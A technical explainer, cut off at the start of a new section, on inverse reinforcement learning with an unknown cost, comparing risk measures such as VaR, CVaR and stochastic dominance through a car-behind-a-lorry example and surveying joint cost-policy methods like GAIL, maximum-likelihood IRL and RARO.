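# Inverse reinforcement learning with an unknown cost: inferring cost and policy together, and guaranteeing no more risk than the expert

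## What is unknown, and what would "no riskier than the expert" mean?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes down a numerical objective, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that does well by it. Writing down the objective is often the hard part, and demonstrating the behaviour is much easier. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the curb and from pedestrians, a slight preference for the middle lane and many other things. They could both drive, but neither felt able to state the weights with any confidence.

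Most of the literature states the objective as a reward to maximise. A cost is a reward with the sign reversed, so lower is better, and it is the more natural term for discussing risk. The expert is the person or policy whose behaviour the learner observes. A learner trained on that behaviour may go on to drive a car or lift a patient out of bed, although nobody wrote down the cost that the expert was keeping low. Before it does, we would like to know that it runs no more risk than the expert did, and "no more risk" can mean at least six different things.

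### A car behind a lorry

A car is stuck behind a slow lorry on a two-lane road. The driver can follow until the lorry turns off, which loses a minute, or overtake. Overtaking loses no time, but in 5 runs out of 100 the car scrapes an oncoming vehicle.

This is a Markov decision process, the standard model of acting step by step under uncertainty. It has a set of states (behind the lorry, on the open road, scraped), a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, and the probabilities of the next state for each state and action. After overtaking, these probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05. "Markov" means they depend only on the current state and action. The process also has a cost function c(s, a), which assigns a number to each state and action. Here, following costs 1, stopping after a scrape costs 15, and everything else costs 0.

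A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in one run, and its total cost C is the sum of the costs along the way. Many papers multiply the cost at step t by γᵗ, with a discount factor γ below 1, so that later costs count for less; for the lorry, γ can be 1. Because the road is random, C is random too, so each policy has a distribution of total cost. The expert in this example always follows, so the demonstrations are identical records of following and then driving on. The learner knows everything in the model except the cost function.

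The occupancy measure of a policy is how often, in expectation, it visits each state-action pair. Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, write it as d(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a). The expert's occupancy is 1 on following and 1 on driving along the open road. A learner that always overtakes has 1 on overtaking, 0.95 on the open road and 0.05 on the scrape. Multiplying each entry by its cost and summing gives the average total cost, which is 1 for the expert and 0.05 × 15 = 0.75 for the learner. So the occupancy measure determines the average total cost under any cost function, but not the spread of total cost, because it does not record which visits happened in the same run. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, call methods that match only the occupancy measure risk-neutral.

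There are three ways to learn a policy from demonstrations. Behavioural cloning copies the expert's actions by supervised learning and needs no access to the environment (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). A second approach uses inverse reinforcement learning to find a cost under which the expert's behaviour is optimal, then ordinary reinforcement learning to compute the policy that minimises it. Adversarial imitation learns the cost and policy together, repeatedly updating the cost to expose the remaining differences between the policy and the expert, and the policy to reduce them.

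### Why demonstrations do not fix the cost

Suppose the learner knows the road, assumes that the expert minimises average cost, and wants to recover two numbers: a, the cost of following the lorry, and b, the cost of a scrape. Following minimises average cost exactly when a ≤ 0.05b. Every pair that satisfies this inequality fits the records perfectly, so even a million more records would not help the learner choose between them.

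The pair a = 0, b = 0 fits because every policy is optimal under a cost of zero, including the expert's, as *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains. In practice, a linear-programming solver may return a constant reward unless further constraints rule it out, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) warns. Rescaled costs fit equally well, so (1, 25) cannot be distinguished from (2, 50). It also cannot be distinguished from (1, 400), although the two differ greatly in how much a scrape matters. Even a = −1, b = 0 fits, which would mean that the driver likes sitting behind lorries.

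In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell characterised the set of all rewards that make a given policy optimal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch stress in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not uniquely determine the reward. The set of costs consistent with the expert's behaviour is usually called the feasible set. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) note in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* that this set is unbounded under each of the three common models of how experts behave.

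The true pair in the example, (1, 15), is not in the feasible set. At those costs, following costs 0.25 more per trip on average. The expert accepts this to avoid a 5% chance of a scrape, much as people buy insurance. A learner that assumes the expert minimises average cost will infer that a scrape costs at least 20 rather than 15, even though it gets the behaviour right. One way to avoid this mistake is to infer the expert's attitude to risk together with the cost, as in work by Singh and colleagues that Lacotte and colleagues point to.

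How much ambiguity remains depends on the assumed model of the expert. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly what would remain undetermined even with infinite data. Trajectories from an optimal expert leave more ambiguity than almost any other data source it studies. An expert who makes mistakes reveals more. Suppose the expert picks each action with probability proportional to exp(−βQ), where Q is the average cost of taking that action and then acting optimally, and β is a known number that sets how strongly the expert prefers lower-cost actions. The frequency of each mistake then depends on how much extra cost it incurs, so the data carry information about the size of cost differences. A cost of zero everywhere would make all actions equally likely, so the data can exclude it,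 and because β is known, they also determine the scale of the cost.

This noisy expert would still behave the same if the cost were changed by potential shaping or, within limits, by moving cost between the possible outcomes of an action. Potential shaping assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the cost of every move from s to s′. After discounting, the amount added when a driver enters a state cancels the amount subtracted when the driver leaves it.

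This leftover freedom is harmless for average costs on the same road but not for tails, as the lorry example shows. Suppose the cost function instead assigns 0.75 to every overtaking manoeuvre and nothing to a scrape. Every policy keeps the same average cost, and a noisy expert of the kind just described would behave identically under both cost functions, so no number of demonstrations on this road could distinguish them. But the overtaking learner, which risks a loss of 15 under the original cost, now has a total cost of 0.75 on every run, always lower than the expert's.

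Skalse and colleagues propose a sensible test: check whether all the costs that fit lead to the same answer in the application at hand. Computing an optimal policy for the same environment usually passes, but comparing tails may not. Moving to a new environment is a bigger problem. If rain raises the chance of a scrape to 0.2, overtaking has an average cost of 3 under the original cost function but still 0.75 under the repriced one. For rewards that may depend on the next state, they prove that the learned reward can be essentially unconstrained wherever the new transition probabilities differ from the old.

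### Six senses of "no riskier"

Suppose for now that the cost is known. Majumdar and Pavone (2017) ask in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* whether a passenger would be content to hear that an autonomous car does not crash on average. They also observe that a car whose goal is never to crash would never leave the garage. Most useful notions of risk lie between the average and the worst case. C_L and C_E denote the total costs of the learner and the expert.

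**Average cost.** The learner is no riskier if the mean of C_L is at most the mean of C_E.

The **value at risk (VaR)** at level α is the smallest number z such that total cost exceeds z with probability at most α. With α = 0.05, at least 95 runs in 100 cost no more than the VaR. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008) write in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* that VaR does not control losses beyond it, so the largest loss can grow without changing the VaR. They count this as a possible advantage when the data on extreme losses are poor.

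**Conditional value at risk (CVaR)** at level α is the average total cost over the worst fraction α of runs, or CVaR(α) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR(u) du. At α = 1 it is the ordinary average, and as α shrinks it approaches the worst case. If the worst fraction cuts through a block of runs with equal cost, only part of the block counts, so CVaR is not always the mean of the losses above VaR. Sarykalin and colleagues use a different convention, writing 0.95 where the definition here has 0.05. Banking supervisors moved their guidelines for market risk from VaR to CVaR in 2014.

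**Stochastic dominance** requires that, for every cost level z, the learner's total cost is no more likely than the expert's to exceed z: P(C_L > z) ≤ P(C_E > z). *Simplification of Risk Averse POMDPs with Performance Guarantees* (2024) gives an equivalent definition using the averages of all monotonic functions of the outcome. In other words, anyone who prefers lower costs would accept the learner in place of the expert, whatever their attitude to risk.

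A safety limit requires the total of a second cost function, separate from the one the policy minimises, to stay below a number D. This second cost might measure near misses or time above the speed limit. A Markov decision process with such limits is called a constrained Markov decision process. The limit can apply to an average or, as in *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025), to a risk measure such as CVaR.

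"No riskier than the expert" could mean that a particular bad event, such as a collision, occurs in the learner's trajectories no more often than in the expert's. Majumdar and Pavone consider such probability limits suitable for yes-or-no events but unsuitable where the size of the loss matters.

The lorry separates these senses. The expert's total cost is always 1. The learner's is 0 in 95% of runs and 15 in 5%.

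| Measure | Expert | Learner | Learner no riskier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 0.75 | yes |
| VaR at level 0.05 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| VaR at level 0.04 | 1 | 15 | no |
| CVaR at level 0.05 | 1 | 15 | no |
| CVaR at level 0.10 | 1 | 7.5 | no |
| CVaR at level 0.75 | 1 | 1 | yes, just |
| Chance of total cost above 10 | 0 | 0.05 | no, so no dominance |
| Chance of a scrape | 0 | 0.05 | no |
| Limit of one scrape in ten runs | within | within | both comply |

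VaR at level 0.05 is the measure in the table most favorable to the learner, and also the most fragile. Scrapes make up exactly 5% of runs, so VaR at that level just misses them, and lowering the level to 0.04 raises the learner's VaR from 0 to 15. If a scrape cost 150 instead of 15, the learner's VaR at level 0.05 would still be 0, while its average cost would rise to 7.5 and its CVaR to 150. CVaR changes more smoothly with the level. At level 0.10, the worst tenth of runs is half scrapes and half clear runs, so the learner's CVaR is 7.5. It falls to the expert's CVaR only when the tail includes three quarters of all runs.

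Among the senses of "no riskier" that concern total cost, dominance implies all the others. *Law-Invariant Return and Star-Shaped Risk Measures* (2023) notes that dominance is equivalent to having no higher VaR at any level. CVaR is an average of VaRs, so dominance also implies no higher CVaR at any level, including α = 1, where CVaR is the ordinary average. *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) proves the corresponding ordering for Markov decision processes.

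None of these implications holds in reverse from a single level. Suppose an expert's total cost is 0 in 96% of runs and 100 in 4%, while a learner's is always 10. At level 0.05 the learner has a much lower CVaR (10 against 80), but a higher average (10 against 4) and a higher VaR (10 against 0). Rockafellar and Uryasev state in the abstract of *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* that portfolios with low CVaR necessarily have low VaR. This is true because VaR never exceeds CVaR, but it bounds the learner's VaR by the expert's CVaR, a much weaker bound than the expert's VaR. A guarantee about CVaR at one level therefore needs a separate guarantee about the average, so Lacotte and colleagues minimise average cost subject to a limit on CVaR.

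Safety limits and named events differ from the other senses of "no riskier" because total cost can hide the quantity that matters. Suppose an expert arrives twenty minutes late in 5% of runs, at a cost of 20, and a learner scrapes something in 5% of runs, at a cost of 15, and all other runs cost nothing. The learner dominates the expert, even though only the learner ever hits anything. Dominance controls a named event only where the event coincides with total cost passing some level, for instance where a collision costs more than everything else that could happen in a run combined. If the learner's trajectories had exactly the same distribution as the expert's, the learner would be no riskier in any of the six senses, whatever the cost, provided that the expert kept within the safety limits.

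### Compared with the expert, the best policy or a threshold

A guarantee phrased as "close to the expert" can rest on any of three comparisons, which are easy to confuse. The simplest is with the expert. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines an imitating policy as one whose expected reward is at least the expert's, or equivalently, whose expected cost is no higher than the expert's.

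*Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) bounds a different gap, between the learner and the best possible policy under the expert's cost. The best policy costs no more than the expert's, so a learner within ε of the best is at most ε worse than the expert. But a learner at most ε worse than the expert is guaranteed to be within ε of the best only if the expert is optimal. Behind the lorry, overtaking has the lowest average cost, and the expert's average cost is 0.25 higher. By CVaR at level 0.05, following is best and the expert is optimal. So whether an expert counts as flawed can depend on the risk measure.

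A fixed threshold does not depend on the expert's risk. A regulator might allow one scrape per hundred runs, for example. If the expert scrapes more often than that, a learner that is no riskier than the expert may still exceed the limit. A learner can also stay within the limit while being riskier than an expert who never scrapes.

The unknown scale of the cost also affects the three comparisons differently. Doubling every cost doubles the total costs of both the expert and the learner, so it doesn't change which is riskier. A threshold of 10 is meaningless until the units are fixed. The size of a gap also depends on the scale. Brown and Niekum note that rescaling the reward can put the gap to the best policy anywhere between zero and infinity, and they fix the scale by assumption before bounding the gap. Lacotte and colleagues use the expert's own CVaR as the threshold, which is in effect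 a comparison with the expert because the threshold changes with the cost.

### A guarantee without knowing the cost

The tail and average calculations all assumed a = 1 and b = 15. The learner knows neither value, and the feasible set includes costs under which overtaking is disastrous.

One response is to require that the learner be no riskier than the expert under every cost in some class. That is, R(learner, c) ≤ R(expert, c) for every c in the class, where R(π, c) is the chosen risk measure of policy π under cost c. Abbeel and Ng proved a guarantee of this sort for average cost, up to an error ε, when the reward is a weighted sum of known features and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most one. Their learner doesn't need to recover the true weights, because it does about as well as the expert under any weights that meet this condition.

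The worst-case excess depends heavily on the class of cost functions considered. The class has to be bounded, because otherwise scaling up a cost function could make any excess arbitrarily large. Brown and Niekum make the absolute weights sum to one, so the worst case puts all the weight on whichever feature differs most between expert and learner. For the lorry, the features are delays per run (expert 1, learner 0) and scrapes per run (expert 0, learner 0.05). The worst cost function for the overtaking learner rewards delay, which gives the learner an excess of 1. That cost function fits the demonstrations perfectly, so only an assumption from outside the data can rule it out. If we assume that neither delays nor scrapes are desirable, the worst excess falls to 0.05.

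A wide class of costs also leaves little room to improve on the expert. If the class contains the negative of every cost in it, a learner whose average is no higher than the expert's for every cost must have the same average as the expert for every cost, so it cannot do better on any of them.

The other response is to weight the candidate costs by their posterior probability given the demonstrations. Suppose following costs 1, and the posterior gives a scrape a cost of 15 with probability 0.9 and 40 with probability 0.1. Averaged over both possibilities, the learner's cost is 0.875, below the expert's 1, so it passes. It fails the worst-case test because its expected cost is 2 when a scrape costs 40. Lazzati and Metelli, in their work on reward centroids, regard averaging as a reasonable compromise between the pessimism of the worst case and the optimism of picking any one cost that fits.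 They also show that giving equal prior weight to all rewards between −1 and 1, which seems neutral, favours some expert policies over others.

Both the true cost and the outcome of each run are uncertain, and both distributions have tails. Brown and Niekum bound a VaR over the candidate costs, but under each candidate they measure an average over runs. A learner can therefore score well on that bound and still scrape one car in twenty.

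## How can a cost and a policy be inferred together?

A learner given only demonstrations needs a policy to run. It also needs a cost, or at least a class of costs, to state any guarantee about that policy. It can look for the cost first and then compute a policy, copy the policy first and then look for a cost that explains it, or search for both at once.

Most methods of all three kinds share one model of the expert, a close relative of the noisy expert described earlier. The expert chooses the policy π that minimises

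E_π[total cost] − H(π).

Here E_π is the average over runs of π, and H(π), the causal entropy, is the expected discounted sum of −log π(a|s) along a run. Entropy is zero for a policy that always takes the same action in a given state, and it grows as the policy's choices become more random. With this bonus, every cost function has exactly one best policy. That policy picks each action with probability proportional to exp(−Q), as the noisy expert does, but Q is now reduced by the entropy of later choices. Giving entropy a weight of 1 also fixes the unit of cost.

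The smallest case has one state and two actions with no later effects. Suppose the expert picks the first action 80% of the time, and let g be the cost of the second action minus the cost of the first. Under the model, the first action has probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ), which equals 0.8 when g = ln 4, about 1.39.

### Cost first, then policy

The traditional procedure guesses a cost, computes the best policy for it by reinforcement learning, compares that policy's behaviour with the expert's, and corrects the guess. For the two actions, this means raising g until the first action's probability reaches 0.8. For a simulated walking robot, every guess requires a complete reinforcement learning run. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) therefore asked why a learner should infer a cost at all, since a cost explains the expert's behaviour but does not directly specify how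 to act.

### Policy first, then cost

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) reverses the order. It first trains an ordinary classifier to predict the expert's action from the state, then takes the negative logarithm of each predicted probability, −log π(a|s). Used as a cost function, these values already explain the expert's behaviour, but so does every other cost function that differs from them by potential shaping. To pick one, the user must supply a normalisation. In the simplest kind, the user sets the cost of one action in every state, for instance by giving "follow the lorry" a cost of 1. More generally, the user chooses a reference policy μ and specifies the average cost g(s) of its actions in each state.

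The second step is regression. It solves

Q(s, a) = −log π(a|s) − g(s) + γ E[Q(s′, a′)],

where s′ is the next state and a′ is an action that μ picks there. The cost is then c(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Q̄(s) + g(s), with Q̄(s) the average of Q over μ's actions. In the two-action case, suppose we set the first action's cost to 0. Classification finds the 80%, the negative logarithms are 0.22 and 1.61, and the gap is 1.39 without any search.

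In simulation, the method, called GenPQR, recovered the reward more accurately than DeepPQR, an earlier policy-first method that estimates values from records of a single reference action. With 200 trajectories and a rarely used reference action, GenPQR's mean squared error was 0.91, compared with 2.60 for DeepPQR. With 40 actions to choose from, GenPQR's error stayed below 0.5, while DeepPQR's rose above 4.

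The inferred cost depends heavily on the normalisation, though, and behaviour alone can't confirm that the normalisation is right. The error bound also grows as the expert's rarest action becomes rarer, and it fails for an expert like the lorry driver who never overtakes, because log 0 is infinite. Comparing the average costs of two policies in the same environment, however, doesn't require the second step, because potential shaping leaves the difference between them unchanged.

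*Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to many agents that share an environment but have different rewards. The method assumes that a small number of shared patterns generates all the agents' action preferences, so it runs the regression once per pattern instead of once per agent. With 128 agents, this was up to 13 times faster than running GenPQR on each one.

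### Both at once: a game between cost and policy

The joint approach sets up a game. One player picks a policy to keep cost low. The other picks a cost function under which the expert compares well with that policy:

max over c of { min over π of ( E_π[c] − H(π) ) − E_E[c] − ψ(c) }.

E_π[c] is the average total cost of π under c, and E_E[c] is the expert's. The last term, the cost regulariser ψ, is a convex penalty that discourages or forbids some cost functions. Without it, c would overfit a finite set of demonstrations, because Ho and Ermon let c be any function of state and action.

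Ho and Ermon worked out which policy this game produces, starting by replacing policies with occupancy measures. The average total cost, Σ d_π(s, a) c(s, a), is linear in the occupancy measure d_π. Non-negative numbers d(s, a) form a valid occupancy measure if, in every state, the total number of visits equals the starts there plus the discounted arrivals. These conditions are linear, so the valid measures form a convex set. Each valid measure belongs to exactly one memoryless policy, found by dividing d(s, a) by the total for state s. Entropy is strictly concave in d.

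The game's objective is now

L(d, c) = Σ (d − d_E) c − H(d) − ψ(c),

where d_E is the expert's occupancy measure. It is convex in d and concave in c, and under those conditions a minimax theorem lets us swap the order of the two players without changing the value. The solution is a saddle point, where neither player can gain by moving alone.

After the swap, the cost player moves second, with d already on the table. The best this player can achieve is the maximum over c of Σ (d − d_E) c − ψ(c). That maximum is, by definition, the convex conjugate of ψ evaluated at d − d_E, written ψ*(d − d_E). What remains is a problem in the policy alone:

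min over π of ψ*(d_π − d_E) − H(π).

Inverse reinforcement learning followed by reinforcement learning gives the same policy as bringing the learner's occupancy measure close to the expert's. The penalty on costs determines how closeness is measured.

| Penalty ψ on cost functions | What ψ* measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Zero (up to a constant) if the occupancy measures are equal, infinite otherwise | Exact matching |
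| Zero inside a cost class, infinite outside | The largest excess of average cost over the expert's within the class | Apprenticeship learning, as in Abbeel and Ng |
| A penalty that adapts to the expert's data | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) |

The middle row is the worst-case excess from the previous section, and the next section covers the bounds that follow from it. Lacotte and colleagues changed the game to account for risk, and their version matches two sets of occupancy measures instead of two single measures.

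The Jensen–Shannon divergence in the last row reflects how well the best possible classifier can tell the learner's state-action pairs from the expert's. GAIL trains such a classifier, D(s, a), to give high values to the learner's pairs and low values to the expert's. In each round, GAIL samples some trajectories from the current policy, improves the classifier by one gradient step, and takes one small policy step with log D as the cost. In the 2016 experiments, on simulated robots more complex than a simple reaching arm, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, on a scale where random behaviour scores zero. It needed few demonstrations but a lot of practice, about as much as the experts had needed to learn from the true cost.

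### What the cost at the saddle point contains

Suppose GAIL succeeds completely with no weight on entropy, the setting Ho and Ermon used for all but one of their tasks. The learner's state-action pairs then look just like the expert's, so the best classifier outputs ½ for each pair. The cost is therefore log ½, about −0.69, for every pair that the learner or the expert visits, and a constant cost doesn't explain the expert's behaviour. In the two-action case, the learner correctly picks the first action 80% of the time, but the cost gap is 0 instead of 1.39. A new policy trained on this final cost could end up with any behaviour.

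With a constant penalty and entropy at full weight, the final cost does keep some information, but perhaps no more than the policy already contains. The cost could be, for example, c(s, a) = −log π_E(a|s), where π_E is the expert's policy. The entropy-adjusted cost of any policy π is then the expected discounted sum of log π(a|s) − log π_E(a|s), which is a sum of Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences. A KL divergence measures the difference between two probability distributions. It is never negative and is zero only if they are the same. The expert's policy is therefore the only optimal one, whatever the expert was trying to do.

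In the lorry example, suppose a driver overtakes on one trip in a hundred. The recipe puts a cost of 4.6 on overtaking, 0.01 on following and nothing on a scrape. As with the repriced cost in the previous section, any tail risk calculated from this cost leaves out the scrapes, and the policy derived from it would be the same in rain. The cost that the game produces therefore can't support a guarantee about the true cost.

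### Maximum likelihood in a single loop

The gap of 1.39 came from asking which cost makes the expert's observed choices most probable. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, built a general method on that question. They give the cost function adjustable parameters θ and maximise the expected discounted log-probability of the expert's actions under π_θ, the best entropy-adjusted policy for that cost. The gradient is simple:

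∇L(θ) = E_πθ[Σₜ γᵗ ∇c(sₜ, aₜ)] − E_E[Σₜ γᵗ ∇c(sₜ, aₜ)].

The method raises the cost of actions the learner takes more often than the expert, and lowers the cost of actions the expert takes more often.

The 2022 algorithm improves the policy once per iteration, setting each action's probability proportional to exp(−Q), with Q evaluated for the old policy. It then samples one trajectory from the expert and one from the learner, takes one gradient step on the cost, and repeats. A literal implementation would instead compute π_θ afresh before every cost step, which would bring back the computationally intensive inner loop.

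In the two-action case, the gradient with respect to the gap is 0.8 − p, where p is the learner's current probability of the first action. If the gap starts at zero, p is 0.5, so a step of size 1 raises the gap to 0.30. Then p is 0.574, and the next step adds 0.226 to the gap.

| Step | p before the step | Gap after the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
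| 10 | 0.76 | 1.21 |
| Limit | 0.80 | ln 4 ≈ 1.39 |

These steps use exact averages. If each step instead used one sampled choice from the learner and one from the expert, the first step would be +1 with probability 0.4, −1 with probability 0.1, and 0 otherwise. It would average 0.30 but be much noisier.

The records determine only the gap between the two costs. If we treat the costs as separate parameters, starting both at 5 gives 4.31 and 5.69, while starting both at 0 gives −0.69 and 0.69. If the expert always picked the first action, the gap would grow without limit, because every increase makes the records slightly more probable.

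Zeng and colleagues proved that, with a suitably small step size, the average gap between the learner's log-probabilities and those of π_θ shrinks in proportion to 1/√K over K rounds, and so does the average squared gradient. The proof assumes an exact Q in each round, a smooth cost function and an environment that settles to a steady state under every policy. Under these assumptions, the method converges to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. If the cost is a weighted sum of known features, this point is the best fit overall because the objective is then concave.

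Their experiments, now several years old, used a single expert trajectory on five simulated robots. The version whose cost depended on both state and action scored 2% to 20% below the expert's average, while behavioural cloning scored at least 87% below it on every robot. They also transferred a learned cost that depended only on the state to an ant-like robot with disabled legs. A policy trained there on that cost scored 188, compared with 320 for one trained on the true cost.

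Gradient steps can still overshoot. In the two-action case, a step size of 20 would move the gap from 0 to 6 and make the expert's choices less probable. In *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025) aim to guarantee that the likelihood never falls. Holding the old policy fixed gives them a simple approximation to the log-likelihood. They prove that the true log-likelihood is at least this approximation minus Cε, where ε is the largest change in cost at any state-action pair and C is an explicit constant. The approximation is exact at the old cost, so a new cost that maximises this lower bound can't reduce the likelihood. The argument assumes that the learner finds the exact best policy each time.

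The guarantee is correct, but the constant C is so large that the procedure satisfies the guarantee by keeping the old cost. A discounted occupancy measure sums to 1/(1 − γ), so changing the cost by at most ε everywhere can improve the approximation by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). C is larger than 2A/(1 − γ)², where A is the number of actions, so the penalty always outweighs the gain and the lower bound is highest at the old cost.

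Chen and colleagues note that C is often so large that the updates become too small. Their practical algorithm, PIRO, replaces C with an adjustable coefficient, measures the change in cost only at sampled points, and improves the policy approximately. The proof doesn't cover these changes, so the evidence for PIRO is its test results, which are good on the whole. With one demonstration per task, it matched or beat the expert's average on four of five simulated walking and running robots and reached 93% of the expert's score on the fifth. With ten demonstrations on a task where a robot hand manipulates a pen, it reached only 24% of the expert's score.

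### When the two estimates agree, and how fast they improve

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the game and the likelihood are closely related criteria. For a given class of cost functions, both have the same solutions if the learner knows the expert's behaviour perfectly. With a finite set of demonstrations, they still coincide if the environment is deterministic, but in a random environment they differ by a term that reflects luck in the expert's recorded outcomes.

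Suppose a driver's records contain 100 overtaking manoeuvres and 9 scrapes, though those manoeuvres would lead to 5 on average. The likelihood depends only on what the driver chose to do. The game compares the learner with everything that happened, so the four scrapes due to bad luck count as evidence that the driver minds scrapes less. But when the cost is linear in known features, the game is still a convex problem, while maximising the finite-sample likelihood in general is not. The concavity result of Zeng and colleagues therefore holds for the expert's true distribution of behaviour, or for a deterministic environment. On a finite set of records, their update formula follows the gradient of the game's objective rather than that of the likelihood.

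The 2026 paper also improves the known rate of learning. Earlier bounds on the excess loss shrank in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so a tenfold improvement took a hundred times as much data. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a rate of 1/n for the KL divergence between the expert's distribution over whole trajectories and the learner's. With probability at least 1 − δ, and up to a constant factor,

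KL(expert, learner) ≤ KL(expert, best in class) + (1/β) [ d* log(1/δ)/n + B² log²(1/δ)/(λn²) ].

Here β is the weight on entropy, B bounds the sum of the features over a trajectory, and λ is the smallest curvature of the loss around its minimum. The effective dimension d* equals β times the number of features when the environment is deterministic and the true expert is in the class, and it can be larger otherwise.

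In the proof, a finite sample shifts the average features by an amount of order 1/√n. Because the loss is curved, the cost weights shift by an amount of the same order. The excess loss is at most the product of the two shifts, which is of order 1/n. In the two-action case with 100 observed choices, the standard error is 4 percentage points for the measured 80% and about 0.25 for the estimated gap. The expected divergence is about 1/(2n), or 0.005, which is consistent with the 1/n rate.

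The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The cost is a weighted sum of known, bounded features, and the weights are bounded too.
- The demonstrations are independent, and their number exceeds a threshold that depends on the features, the entropy weight and the curvature.
- The learner knows the environment and solves the game exactly.
- No two sets of weights produce the same behaviour.

The last of these fails even for the lorry, because the driver's choice depends on the cost a of following and the cost b of a scrape only through a − 0.05b. The analysis can be extended by ignoring changes in the cost that don't affect the policy, which leaves the policy well determined and the cost partly unknown. The list does not include realizability, the assumption that some cost in the class explains the expert. If that assumption fails, the first term on the right stays positive however much data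 arrives.

A bound on whole trajectories is more useful here than a bound on occupancy measures because it also restricts the distribution of total cost. But the paper has no experiments, and it leaves open whether any practical algorithm can reach the best possible rate in random environments.

### What practice approximates

The exact results assume that the learner solves the inner problem, finding the best policy for the current cost, but real systems only take a few steps of an approximate method. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization*, point out that this undermines the 2022 convergence proof, which needed accurate Q-values that practical systems don't have. They restore a guarantee for an algorithm that updates the Q-values and the cost together, using separate step sizes so that the Q-values settle faster than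 the cost.

Neural networks cause a separate difficulty. The game is convex in the occupancy measure and concave in the cost, but it is generally not convex or concave in the weights of two networks, so the minimax argument no longer applies when the computer optimises those weights. Zhang and colleagues still prove that their algorithm finds the globally best cost for very wide networks with a single hidden layer. The number of steps grows as ε⁻⁸, where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error takes 256 times as many steps.

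Finite samples affect even the exact version of the game. In a large environment most state-action pairs never appear in the demonstrations, and exact matching would forbid the learner from visiting any of them. Ho and Ermon gave this as their reason for using a softer penalty. A softer penalty lets the learner go where the expert was never recorded, and the demonstrations can't show what happens there. (A Bayesian learner would instead keep a probability for each candidate cost, which a later section takes up.)

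Because of all these choices, two groups can get very different results from the same algorithm. Zeng and colleagues found that f-IRL reached 98% of the expert's score on a simulated humanoid after one demonstration. Chen and colleagues used the same source of demonstrations but standardised the batch sizes and training steps, and got 9%. For GAIL on a two-legged walker, Zeng's group got 21% and Chen's got 75%. Differences this large make tables that compare a paper's own method with baselines weak evidence about which method is best, and weaker evidence still that a particular learned policy is as good as its expert.

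### Language models

For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or part of a word. Appending a token fixes the next state, so the environment is deterministic, which is the case where the game and the likelihood agree on finite data. The standard way to learn from demonstrations is supervised fine-tuning, a form of behavioural cloning that trains the model to reproduce expert answers. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes joint learning as the fine-tuning objective with the added constraint that the policy must be optimal under some reward model. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that token-level fine-tuning is equivalent to a form of inverse reinforcement learning. It then recovers a reward for each token from the fine-tuned model, so the policy is again learned before the reward.

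A joint method is more useful when the demonstrations omit part of the behaviour. Expert answers usually come without the reasoning that led to them, and the likelihood of an answer is a sum over every chain of reasoning that could have produced it. There are far too many chains to compute this sum. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) avoids it by learning a reward for answers together with the policy. The method starts from the same gradient as maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning, with one term for expert answers and another for the model's own answers.

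RARO uses a single language model in two roles, policy and critic. The policy reasons and writes an answer. The critic compares that answer with the expert's and tries to identify the expert's, or declares a tie. The critic receives a reward for being right, the policy receives one when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's, and both can receive a partial reward for a tie. Reinforcement learning trains the two roles together, and a store of old answers keeps the critic from losing what it learned earlier.

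An earlier design, which showed the critic one answer at a time, had the problem of the uninformative saddle point. As the policy approached the expert, the critic's judgements became random, which destabilised training. Comparing answers in pairs and allowing ties fixed this.

Cai and colleagues compared RARO with other methods that use no automatic checker of answers. On Countdown, a puzzle where four numbers are combined to make 24, RARO improved the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model by 13.7% over the best of these methods, and nearly matched reinforcement learning with a checker. On a set of mathematics problems, the gain was 8.2% with a 7-billion-parameter model. In poetry writing, where GPT-5 judged the model's poems against the expert's, the win rate rose by 19.1%. These figures are averages over many questions, so they don't show how bad the worst answers are. The critic also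 compares each answer only with an expert's, so it doesn't provide a fixed cost function that could be used to state a guarantee.

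## When does imitation keep the average cost at the expert's level?

The oldest guarantee that covers a whole class of cost functions compares the learner and the expert on a short list of totals.

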